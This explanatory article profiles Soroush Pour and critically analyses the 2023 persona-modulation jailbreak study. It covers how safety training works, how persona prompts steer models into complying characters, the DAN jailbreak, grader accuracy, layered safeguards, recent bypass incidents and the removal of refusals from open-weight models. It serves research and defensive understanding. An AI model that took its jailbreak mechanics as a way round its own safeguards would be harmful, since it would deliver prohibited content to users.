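# Soroush Pour on red-teaming, jailbreaks and the limits of AI safeguards

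## Who is Soroush Pour, and what does he argue about AI safeguards?

Soroush Pour is a software engineer in Sydney. He and the engineer Alex Browne started Harmony Intelligence in 2023 to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Pour runs the company, which now sells cybersecurity. He also hosted The AGI Show, a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match the full range of human abilities. In 2023 he and five co-authors published a study in which they got leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write things the models' developers had trained them to refuse, including instructions for making methamphetamine.

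Pour argues that a developer's own assurance that its model is safe is not enough, because people can bypass the model's safety training cheaply. He concludes that some rule should require outside evaluation.

Pour makes the claim about safety training jointly with his co-authors. In a LessWrong post, *Scalable And Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks For Language Models Via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade--Montixi and colleagues call the standard way of training models "not adequate for model robustness" and say that fifteen attacks can be developed for under two dollars and in under ten minutes. The call for compulsory testing is his alone. In a lightning talk, *Third-Party Evals*, Pour (2024) said that evaluations and audits need to become "on some level, mandatory", because a requirement would push AI companies to do the tests and take them seriously. He did not say who should carry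 them out, and a company could in principle meet such a requirement with its own staff. He probably meant outside testers, since he was speaking as the head of a third-party testing firm.

The inference about developers' assurances appears in neither the forum post nor the talk. It is fair, but the jailbreaks alone are not enough to support it. Safety training is one of several safeguards, so a developer whose model is jailbroken can still point to its filters and account checks.

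### How safety training works, and how people get round it

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, some of it about chemistry and computer security. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

Safety training comes afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example conversations, some of which show a refusal: a harmful request, then a reply declining it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements as a score. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

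average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, and β sets the price of drifting away from the model as it was before this stage. Raters tend to prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, so the model comes to refuse.

Two features of that formula matter for Pour's argument. The average covers only the requests the developer used in training, so it gives no guarantee about a request unlike any of them. The penalty for drifting discourages large changes, which keeps the model fluent but also preserves most of what it learned in pre-training, so the model can still produce the chemistry even though training has made it tend to refuse.

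A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Pour and his co-authors studied persona modulation, a kind of jailbreak that steers the model into playing a character who would comply. Their attack was "black-box", meaning the attacker only sends text and reads the replies and cannot see the model's inner workings. It was also "transferable", meaning prompts developed against one model worked on others.

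Developers know that refusals can fail, so many add other safeguards. They filter what users type and what the model writes, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and limit who can use the most capable systems. All of these depend on where the model runs. When people use a model through a company's service, every request passes through the company's computers. The company can block or log requests, close accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"). Whoever has a copy can run it without filters or train it further until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

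The 2023 study covered both situations. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were services run by OpenAI and Anthropic, while the third target was a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A successful jailbreak therefore means something different in each case. OpenAI and Anthropic could respond with new training or a better filter. For a downloaded Llama, refusal was almost the only safeguard that came with the file, and the owner had easier ways to remove it than prompting.

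### Red-teaming, evals and audits

Pour lists red-teaming, evals and audits together when he describes his company's early work. They are different activities and support different conclusions, though people often use the words loosely.

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test with a score. To measure a capability, such as helping with hacking, a tester might give a model a fixed set of break-in tasks on isolated computers and count how many it completes. To test the safeguards, a tester might send a fixed list of harmful requests and have a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, label the replies. The share labelled harmful is the harmful completion rate, the main measure in the persona modulation study. OpenAI also distinguishes between capabilities and safeguards in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

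A raw score on a capability eval is weak evidence of danger by itself, because a model may do well at something that any competent person with a search engine can also do. The more relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than with other available sources. Measuring uplift requires a human baseline, which Pour used as an example in his talk when he explained what makes an eval worth running.

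In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately attack a system, with permission or for research, and change tactics as they learn what works rather than following a fixed list of tests. One successful attack proves that the system has a vulnerability, but a month of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that it has none, since the next attacker may think of something the team did not. In the persona modulation study, Pour and his co-authors combined red-teaming with evaluation by searching for attacks as a red team would, then scoring the results as in an eval.

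An audit checks a developer's conduct against a standard or a promise. An auditor might ask whether the developer tested the version it released, or whether it acted on a bad result. Audits need access to records and staff as well as to the model, so they are the hardest of the three to carry out without the developer's cooperation.

External testing is any of this work done by people outside the developer. The usual argument for it is independence. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise. It also notes that general-purpose AI does not yet have the equivalent of the legal protections and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) that encourage outside testers in software security. OpenAI also favours outside evaluations, saying they provide additional evidence for claims about a model. A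 large developer and its critics therefore agree that outside testing is valuable. Pour's talk goes further on whether developers should be free to decline it.

### From fintech to AI safety

Pour worked at ordinary technology companies before moving into AI safety. He met Browne at Duke University, and both were among the first twenty employees of Plaid, a financial technology company in San Francisco, where Pour set up the first cybersecurity team. After leaving Plaid, he spent eighteen months travelling and reading about food sustainability. By the time of Blackbird's *Spotlight On* (2020), an interview by an investor's newsletter, he was automating laboratory work at Vow, a Sydney company that grows meat from animal cells. He later headed technology there, with a team of 35.

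Pour explained his next move in Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors*. He had followed AI since about 2014, saw it reach an inflection point, and concluded that it "was coming really fast and we're really not ready for it".

Pour's podcast, the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*, began before the company and ran for fifteen episodes, including a short introduction, between November 2022 and June 2024. In his LessWrong announcement, *The AGI Show podcast*, he said he was working full-time on AGI alignment (the problem of making very capable AI do what people intend) and was aiming the show at technical listeners who were not specialists. He was fairly new to the field. In the notes to an October 2023 episode, he recommended AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course he had taken and found "crucial to my understanding of the field".

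The early episodes were about when AGI would arrive, and Browne was a guest on two of them. Later episodes covered safety research, and some of their guests study how safeguards fail. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, appeared in November 2023. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT and a co-author of the jailbreak study, discussed the limitations of RLHF in the last episode. Hosting these guests does not show that Pour agrees with them. According to the show notes, only the sixth episode is about Pour's own views. In it, he and the robotics founder Hunter Jay forecast when AGI and superintelligence will arrive. The notes for that episode do not mention safeguards.

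He has written little, perhaps partly because of his temperament. He praised a "bias for action" to Blackbird in 2020, and in the 2024 talk he complained about people who write about the importance of evals when they could be building them.

### Harmony Intelligence

Harmony initially focused on "catastrophic risk evaluations and red-teaming", according to *Harmony Intelligence*, a profile on the job board of its main investor, Airtree. In October 2024 Pour said it was "focused exclusively" on catastrophic-risk evals, red-teaming and audit. The company was then a year old and had four research engineers. It was a public benefit company, a form that gives its mission equal weight with shareholder returns. Its clients had been two leading AI labs, a major government and a research funder, none of which he named. Most of its work tested whether new models posed specific catastrophic risks, with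 an emphasis on hacking and models' ability to act autonomously.

Pour also counted two papers among the first year's results. One, on automated red-teaming, is almost certainly the persona modulation study, though the forum post credits that study to six named people and does not mention the company. The other is the AI Risk Repository, a regularly updated database of AI risks that Harmony worked on with MIT's FutureTech group. The repository does not test models, so it does not directly support the claim that safety training fails.

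In March 2025, five months after the talk, Harmony Intelligence announced US$3 million in seed funding, led by Airtree, to build defences against AI-powered cyberattacks. Its main product was now to be automated penetration testing software, which would continuously attack a customer's systems and report weak points before criminals found them. In the announcement, the company still advertised its earlier work, including help with cybersecurity tests of frontier models for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies. Startup Daily's *US-Australian cybersecurity startup hacks $4.75 million Seed round* (2025) described Harmony as a cybersecurity startup. Pour told Stockhead that the world would need many new tools and institutions to cope with AI, and that cybersecurity was the first part of the problem the company was trying to solve. He expected to have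 a product on the market within six months.

In 2026 the company sells security reviews. CyberSecTools' *Harmony Intelligence*, an entry in a directory of security vendors, describes audits of web applications and APIs. An AI agent looks for vulnerabilities in the customer's code, and the company's experts check what it finds. Customers buy this as a managed engagement, unlike the always-on software in the 2025 plan. In its recruiting text, Harmony Intelligence says its current focus is "preventing AI risks related to cybersecurity" and lists evaluations of frontier models under past achievements.

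In 2024 Harmony offered to audit AI models, and in 2026 it uses an AI model to audit other people's software. This change affects how much to discount Pour's view of regulation. When he called for compulsory evals, he was running a company that sold them, and such a rule would have brought it customers. The business Harmony now describes has much less to gain from such a rule.

### The public record

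Pour's statements on safeguards amount to a handful of items, and they differ in whose views they express.

- 2023: the persona modulation study and its LessWrong summary. Pour is the third of six authors, after Rusheb Shah and Quentin Feuillade--Montixi and before Arush Tagade, Casper and Javier Rando. Its conclusions belong to all six.
- August 2024: testimony to the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. According to the Australian Government (2026), the Senate set the committee up in March 2024 and the committee delivered its final report that November. Pour appeared as Harmony's chief executive, and the policy group Good Ancestors lists the company's opening statements beside its own in *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*. He warned the senators of AI-powered threats to elections, computer systems and biosecurity.
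- 24 October 2024: the talk on third-party evals, which FAR.AI published with a transcript. Here he speaks for himself and his company, and it is the clearest source for his wish to see testing made compulsory.
- March 2025: the funding announcement and the press interviews around it. Pour talks about criminals who attack with AI and the defences that companies will need. Whether a model refuses a harmful request, the subject of the 2023 study, does not come up.

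## What did the persona modulation study find?

The persona modulation study is the only item in Pour's record backed by measurements. He and five co-authors posted it in November 2023, and its results describe GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B (a fine-tuned Llama) as they were then, several generations of models ago. Shah, Feuillade Montixi and colleagues also presented a version titled *Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation* at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. That version lists five authors, without Casper.

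The underlying technique was Quentin Feuillade--Montixi's, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their post. Their contribution was to automate it by having a language model they had already jailbroken write the persona prompts for use on another model. GPT-4 could do this but GPT-3.5 generally could not, so they suggest that more capable models may be better attackers.

### The design and the headline numbers

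The authors worked with 43 categories of prohibited content, from promoting xenophobia to spreading malware, and had GPT-4 write one request for each. They collected 45 responses per category from each model under attack, or 1,935 per model, and 20 per category without the attack, or 860 per model. A classifier then labelled every response harmful or harmless. The authors left optional moderation filters off, so the study tested safety training but did not measure how much a filter would have caught.

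| Model | Harmful without the attack | Harmful under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% (2 of 860) | 42.48% (822 of 1,935) | 183 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% (12 of 860) | 61.03% (1,181 of 1,935) | 44 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% (2 of 860) | 35.92% (695 of 1,935) | 154 |

The paper reports the percentages, and the counts and ratios are calculated from them. One sentence in the paper swaps the rates under attack for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the results table and the abstract match the order above.

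The abstract describes GPT-4's rate under attack as 185 times the rate before modulation. That figure comes from dividing the rounded percentages (42.5 by 0.23), and the counts give 183. A bigger problem is that the rate before modulation is based on only two flagged responses. The ratio would have been about 365 if the classifier had flagged one response, and about 122 if it had flagged three. A simple 95% interval for the rate before modulation runs from about 0.03% to 0.84%, which puts the ratio anywhere from roughly 50 to 1,500.

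The ratio also ranks the models oddly. Claude 2 gave harmful responses most often under attack but has by far the smallest ratio, because it had twelve flagged responses without the attack, while the other models had two each. The difference in percentage points is a better summary. It is about 42 for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 2 and 36 for Vicuna.

The rise is not in doubt. The 45 responses in a category all answer the same request, so they are not independent tests, and a proper margin of error would be wider than 1,935 responses suggest. But GPT-4's two flagged responses without the attack came from at most two categories, while 37 of the 43 categories produced at least one under attack. That difference is too large to be explained by any reasonable allowance for clustering.

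The low starting rate of 0.23% is harder to interpret. Many of the requests gave GPT-4 little to refuse, so the figure isn't simply the rate at which its refusals failed. GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing very explicit requests, and the authors admit that some of the results missed their target. For the category of advocating genocide, it wrote a general question about population control, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. The experiment therefore shows how far a persona changes the content of an answer, but only sometimes how far it overcomes a refusal.

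Mild requests are a common flaw in jailbreak research and can distort results in either direction. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined another study whose 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on adult dating apps. The models in that study appeared to fail between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak, because answering an innocent question counted as a failure. The classifier in the persona modulation study looked for harm in the answer, so the mild requests lowered the rate of harmful answers recorded without a jailbreak.

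Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that a "success rate" can mislead when it counts any hit across many attempts. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time, so a rate counted this way will look alarming whatever the attack. The persona modulation study's harmful completion rate avoids this problem because it counts every response once. The problem does affect the study's claim to have succeeded in 36 of 43 categories on all three models, and in 42 of 43 on at least one, because a single flagged response out of 45 counts as success, and a few mistakes by the classifier could produce that.

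### Is the measured rate a lower bound?

The classifier was a language model prompted with a template called PICT, which Feuillade--Montixi had published earlier in 2023. The template describes the text the model will see and the quality to look for, then requests a verdict. To check the classifier, the authors labelled 300 responses by hand, 120 as harmful and 180 as harmless, and compared their labels with the classifier's.

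The classifier's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, was 0.91. Its recall, the share of harmful responses that it flagged, was 0.66. These figures imply that it caught about 79 of the 120 harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 180 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.4%. Because it missed about a third of the harmful responses, the authors call their results "likely only a lower bound" on the harm the attack produced.

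That reasoning covers the misses and leaves out the false alarms. Both enter the measured rate:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The measured rate is too low when most responses are harmful, because misses outnumber false positives, and too high when few are, because there are many harmless responses to mislabel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel when the true rate of harmful responses equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For this classifier, that is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.342), or about 12%. The persona modulation study's lower bound holds on average only when the true rate is above that point.

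The overall rates for all three models are well above 12%. Solving the formula for the true rate gives about 62% for GPT-4, 92% for Claude 2 and 51% for Vicuna, so judging by their own labels, the authors were right to think they had undercounted. That conclusion doesn't hold for the categories with the lowest rates. Six categories, including malware, average under 12% across the three models, and for theft, at 2.96%, every flag could be a false alarm.

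The correction assumes that the classifier errs at the same rate on every kind of text, and the study's data contradict that. At a false positive rate of 4.4%, the classifier should have wrongly flagged about 38 of GPT-4's 860 unattacked responses, but it flagged only two. It evidently handled ordinary polite answers well, and the 300 hand-labelled responses included some of these along with attacked ones. The false alarms probably came mostly from responses written in character, where a villainous tone can look like harm. If, for example, half of the 180 harmless responses were unattacked, the false positive rate on the rest would be nearer 9% and the break-even point about 21%.

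An outside test of PICT gives more reason for doubt. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate four models' responses to a range of jailbreaks, then ran nine automated graders on the same 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, PICT's scores were on average 0.23 higher than the human raters'. Its ranking of jailbreaks by effectiveness had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ranking, compared with 0.8 or 0.9 for the best graders. The paper's error figures imply that PICT gave an average score of at least 0.29 to responses that people had rated completely harmless. If its false positive rate on persona modulation were 0.29 and its recall stayed at 0.66, the break-even point would rise to about 46%, and the measured rates for GPT-4 and Vicuna would be overestimates.

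That last calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes two sets of labels. The outside test used different jailbreaks, and some of them produced vague or incoherent text, which is hard to classify for a grader that looks for harmful themes. The human raters in Souly and colleagues' test also judged how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful goal, and a hateful rant or a bomb recipe with no usable detail scores low on that measure. The persona modulation study labelled harmful text, whether or not it was useful. Its lower bound is believable for harmful text, but it doesn't establish a lower bound for useful help.

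Grading jailbreaks reliably is still a problem in the field. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six current graders, not including PICT, on the same human-labelled responses and found that the choice of grader could change the conclusion. One of its two datasets contains only responses in which the model did not refuse, and people judged 73 of those 330 to be successful jailbreaks. The best grader on that dataset had a false positive rate of 3.9%. It would be surprising if PICT, a prompt template from 2023, performed as well, and its 4.4% rate is probably due to many easy cases in the persona modulation study's sample.

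Comparisons between the models are less reliable than the overall rise, because the study gives accuracy figures only for the whole sample, not for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two equally vulnerable models can get different scores if the grader makes different mistakes on each. In one of their examples, two graders often mistook a certain kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1, the successor to Claude 2, for a harmful one. Nobody has shown that PICT made the same mistake on Claude 2, but a corrected rate of 92% for a model trained to refuse is high enough to raise the possibility. The study is poor evidence that Claude 2 was less safe than GPT-4.

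### Offensive speech or dangerous help?

The averages conceal enormous differences between categories. The rates for single models in this table are rounded.

| Category | All three models | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 96.30% | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| Disinformation campaigns | 82.96% | 78% | 87% | 84% |
| Sexism | 80.74% | 82% | 100% | 60% |
| Advice on illegal activities | 62.22% | 67% | 49% | 71% |
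| Support for terrorism | 30.37% | 9% | 73% | 9% |
| Illegal hacking | 22.96% | 13% | 49% | 7% |
| Malware | 10.37% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Theft | 2.96% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

The attack worked best where the harm lies in the opinion expressed. Any fluent writer can produce a xenophobic paragraph, and a model playing a bigot does harm as soon as it speaks in character, whereas malware has to run. Even the category "advice on illegal activities", which sounds like practical help, was tested with a single request that names no crime.

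Each category had only one request, so a low figure could reflect either a hard topic or a badly chosen question. The authors offer two reasons for the weaker results. The automated process sometimes produced personas that had little to do with the harm, and it scored only one reply, whereas a real attacker could continue the conversation. Both reasons suggest that a determined person would succeed more often than the low figures imply.

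The authors also tried a semi-automated attack, in which a person adjusts the assistant's work along the way and then chats with the target model. They report that this produced harmful responses to almost all of their requests, and they used it to get instructions for making methamphetamine from GPT-4. They give examples but no success rate. The 42.5% in the abstract is the fully automated attack's average over all 43 categories, most of which concern attitudes or much less technical misconduct. The abstract mentions drug and bomb instructions just before that figure, so a reader could easily mistake it for the rate at which GPT-4 gave such instructions.

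The human help took little time. The authors estimate that a successful attack took one to four hours by hand and 10 to 30 minutes in semi-automated form, while the fully automated version ran in seconds but worked less well. The forum post puts the cost at under two dollars for fifteen attacks, and the paper puts it at under three dollars per attack, perhaps because the paper counts everything needed for one request as a single attack. Either cost is too low to deter anyone, but it covers only the queries and leaves out the skill that went into devising the method.

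Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post by Shah and colleagues, raised the most important objection. He pointed out that most of the categories involve "promoting" or "supporting" something bad, and the web already has plenty of that. The methamphetamine and bomb instructions were among the few specific items, and he asked whether anyone who knew the subject had checked them and whether the authors had compared them with what the same effort would turn up in a web search. He had briefly tried this with small open models and found them clearly less useful than Wikipedia, though he acknowledged that GPT-4 was far larger and might know much more. In a second comment, which also appears under the copy of the post on the AI Alignment Forum, he summarized the finding by saying that most models will eventually tell you what some unreasonable person would say about a bad thing if you ask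 enough times.

The study did not measure uplift, which Dearnaley was asking about. Its limitations section acknowledges this and says that a fuller measure of harm would consider whether the information is hard to find with a search engine and whether the model lets someone automate a harmful activity. In Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, Rusheb Shah said that for now the attacks mainly got models to "say things that LLM developers don't want them to say", but that the danger might grow as models became more powerful.

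The authors' remark about automation partly answers Dearnaley. Propagandists do not need secret knowledge, but a model can give them a large volume of text in many voices at almost no cost, and disinformation was among the categories where the attack worked best. The existence of similar material on the web does not settle how much a machine that writes it to order would add. The study did not measure that either, since it counted harmful replies without testing whether anyone would believe them or whether they would be cheaper than what propagandists already had.

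The harm an answer about drugs, weapons or malware can do depends on its quality, which jailbreaks can lower. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and found that the ones best at overcoming refusals also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores. They saw a similar decline in an uncensored model, which had no refusals to overcome. But the two most effective jailbreaks in their tests, by a measure that rewards useful detail, use one language model to write plain-language attacks on another. Persona modulation is the same kind of jailbreak, so its answers may have held up better than most, but experts would have to check them to confirm that.

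The study is good evidence that safety training in 2023 did not reliably control what leading models would say, but weak evidence that the models gave criminals much they didn't already have. Pour's stated aim was close to showing the first. "We wanted to show that it was possible", he told Scientific American, and a handful of verified examples is enough to do that, even without the percentages. He also thought the weakness would be hard to remove, because taking on a persona "is a very core thing that these models do". Shah doubted that developers could ever reduce the problem to zero. The study's broader conclusions about safety training as a method and about open models go further than its measurements support.

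### Disclosure

Before publishing, the authors told the organisations responsible for all three models what they had found, to give them time to respond. The paper describes the method in general terms, but the authors withheld the prompts and the details of how they made them, and blacked out the sensitive parts of the drug recipe. They also offered to work with other safety researchers and said they would check whether the same prompts worked on later versions of the models. OpenAI declined to comment to Scientific American, and neither Anthropic nor the Vicuna team had replied before the article appeared.

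Withholding the prompts was a reasonable choice, because the attack cost a few dollars and worked on services open to the public. The authors describe it as a compromise between informing other researchers and helping imitators. But it makes the results harder to verify, because outsiders cannot rerun the attack or grade the full set of responses with a better classifier. The only published check on those responses is the authors' own labelling of 300 of them.

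## Do safeguards still fail, and what does that mean for open-weight models?

Shah and colleagues drew conclusions of very different strength from one experiment. The most modest is that an attacker could get past the safety training of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna, and the examples in the paper prove it. They also conclude that the training methods of 2023 were inadequate to make models robust. In their forum post they go further, saying that models like GPT-4 and Claude 2 "can't be fully aligned to the desires of their creators".

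Persona prompts that GPT-4 wrote also worked on models from other developers, which supports the conclusion that the weakness probably lies in the shared training approach and not in one company's mistake. The evidence is weaker than a test on three models suggests, though, because Vicuna was trained on output from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and so is not fully independent. The study also had no model trained in some other way for comparison, and it didn't establish whether the method was at fault or developers had applied too little of it. Developers already practised adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data, but the study doesn't show what a round of it against persona prompts would have achieved.

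Whether models can ever be fully aligned is much harder to settle. If the forum post means only GPT-4 and Claude 2 as they stood in 2023, the statement adds little to the fact that they failed. If it means language models in general, no test of three of them could establish it. That would take a theoretical argument, and the authors cite one by Wolf and colleagues (2023), *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training shrinks the weight of the bad component to some small number α without removing it, and the user's prompt then works like evidence about which component is producing the text:

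odds of bad behaviour = α / (1 − α) × L

where L is how many times likelier the prompt is under the bad component than under the good one. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is ten times likelier under the bad component. Six sentences then bring the odds to about even. A persona suits this purpose well, because a description of a ruthless propagandist usually comes before text that such a person would write.

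If the mixture assumption holds, some prompt will bring the bad behaviour back. The argument doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need to find it, or account for any filter between the model and the user. Alignment also covers what a model does when nobody is attacking it, which the persona modulation study did not examine. Developers now concede the narrower point about jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to them. However, attacks take much more effort than they did in 2023, at least for some kinds of harm.

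### The arms race

Shah and colleagues described an arms race between people who jailbreak models and developers who patch them. They cited DAN, a ChatGPT jailbreak that users rewrote each time OpenAI blocked it and that had reached its eleventh version by 2023. They thought continuing this race would ultimately make AI safer. They also forecast that more capable models could enable stronger attacks, but their evidence was slim, since it was only that GPT-4 wrote better persona prompts than GPT-3.5.

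Red teams now routinely use automated attackers, much as the authors expected, but defenders have improved too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests. According to UK Tech News (2025), the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

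Xander Davies, who works at the institute, attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, not to the models' growing capability. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he gives separate classifiers and extra training as examples. He also says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful categories.

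Most of the 2023 study's 43 categories, such as xenophobia, conspiracy theories and academic cheating, are not the ones developers work hardest to block. So although safeguards against catastrophic harms have improved a lot, they may have improved much less against most of what the study measured. It is probably easier to get a bigoted monologue from a current model than help with a pathogen.

### Layers outside the model

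The authors left optional filters off, so they tested only one of the several layers of defence now in use. The others include filters, which are usually smaller AI models, and monitoring for patterns across many requests or accounts.

Rough arithmetic shows why a developer would want more than one layer of safeguards. Suppose a model's refusals fail 42.5% of the time, as GPT-4's harmful completion rate might suggest, and a filter misses 5% of the harmful exchanges, a figure invented for illustration. If the failures are independent, about 2% of attempts succeed. An attacker who can keep trying would still have a better than even chance of success within 33 attempts, but monitoring can catch the failed attempts along the way. Assuming independence also overstates the protection, because a prompt strange enough to confuse the model may confuse the filter as well.

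Anthropic's current models show how far the emphasis has shifted from refusal to controlling access and monitoring use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

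The same request can therefore be acceptable from a hospital laboratory but blocked for an anonymous customer. Safety training alone cannot reliably distinguish these cases, because a model cannot verify who is typing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

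When Fable 5's filters detect a risky request, they pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Anthropic said at the launch in June 2026 that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside partner ran the test closest to the 2023 experiment, sending Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of which used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none. Other testers, who had more time and freedom, got the following results for Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1.

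| Testers | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty participants | Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A brief first round | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working attack with Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
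| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | An automated attacker with 200 questions | Useful information on two |

Testers still sometimes get past safeguards. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and four of those sessions ended in a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic classed Fable 5.1's contributions as mostly defensive or educational material that its policy allows, and expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. That expectation is not a test result, and Anthropic both wrote the policy and judged the breaks. Both of Gray Swan's successes were on dual-use questions, whose answers have legitimate as well as harmful uses.

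Anthropic also says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This assurance is narrower than it sounds because, in the company's example, a critical jailbreak is easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, works across many tasks, and applies to a model that adds a lot to what the attacker could already do. A jailbreak that doesn't meet one of these criteria could still do damage. The UK institute, which had come closest to a universal jailbreak in June, reportedly had no part in the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

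The system card also contains the best recent evidence for the authors' view of safety training. In Anthropic's tests without additional production safeguards, the 5.1 model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions added to the prompt on Anthropic's own website improved the results. So three years after the persona modulation study, a leading developer could release a more capable model whose trained refusals were in some respects worse, and rely on other safeguards to compensate. Those safeguards make the 2023 finding less dangerous for hosted models, but the reliance on them also suggests that the authors were right not to trust safety training alone.

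### A bypass, a recall and a patch

Fable 5 had been out for three days when a failure of its safeguards caused a political crisis. Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

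Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile given the same tasks to weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard without gaining any new ability. Critics of the persona modulation study had drawn the same distinction between a jailbreak and uplift. A separate dispute that month was about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after launch and that Anthropic rejected the claim.

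Filters also block harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only those. The filter it added in June flagged more routine coding and debugging. At launch, Fable 5 redirected most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A developer under commercial pressure could loosen a filter too far, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

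### The case against releasing the weights

Everything in the June episode depended on Anthropic running the model on computers it controlled. Shah and colleagues see "significant security risks" both in offering a model through a company's service and in releasing it openly. Their experiment is mainly evidence about the first, since they attacked all three models by sending prompts. For open models, they cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who used the parameters of Vicuna, an open model, to develop attacks that sometimes worked on closed models too. The best succeeded 46.9% of the time against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2.

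Vicuna was the least vulnerable of the three models to persona modulation. This isn't evidence that open models are safer, because the study's comparisons between models are unreliable and Vicuna, a smaller model, may be worse at staying in character. Someone who has downloaded a model can also bypass its safeguards without a jailbreak prompt.

Pour has not called for banning or limiting open-weight releases in his known public statements on safeguards. The argument below follows from the study's subject, but nobody should attribute its conclusion to him.

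The outer layers of safeguards work only while the model runs on the developer's systems. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open model, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

That leaves the model's own safety training, which the owner can undo by training the model further or altering its parameters. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026) reports that researchers from the university and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one. A model that withstood every prompt in the persona modulation study could still lose its refusals if its owner retrained it, so the case against open weights does not depend on that study's results.

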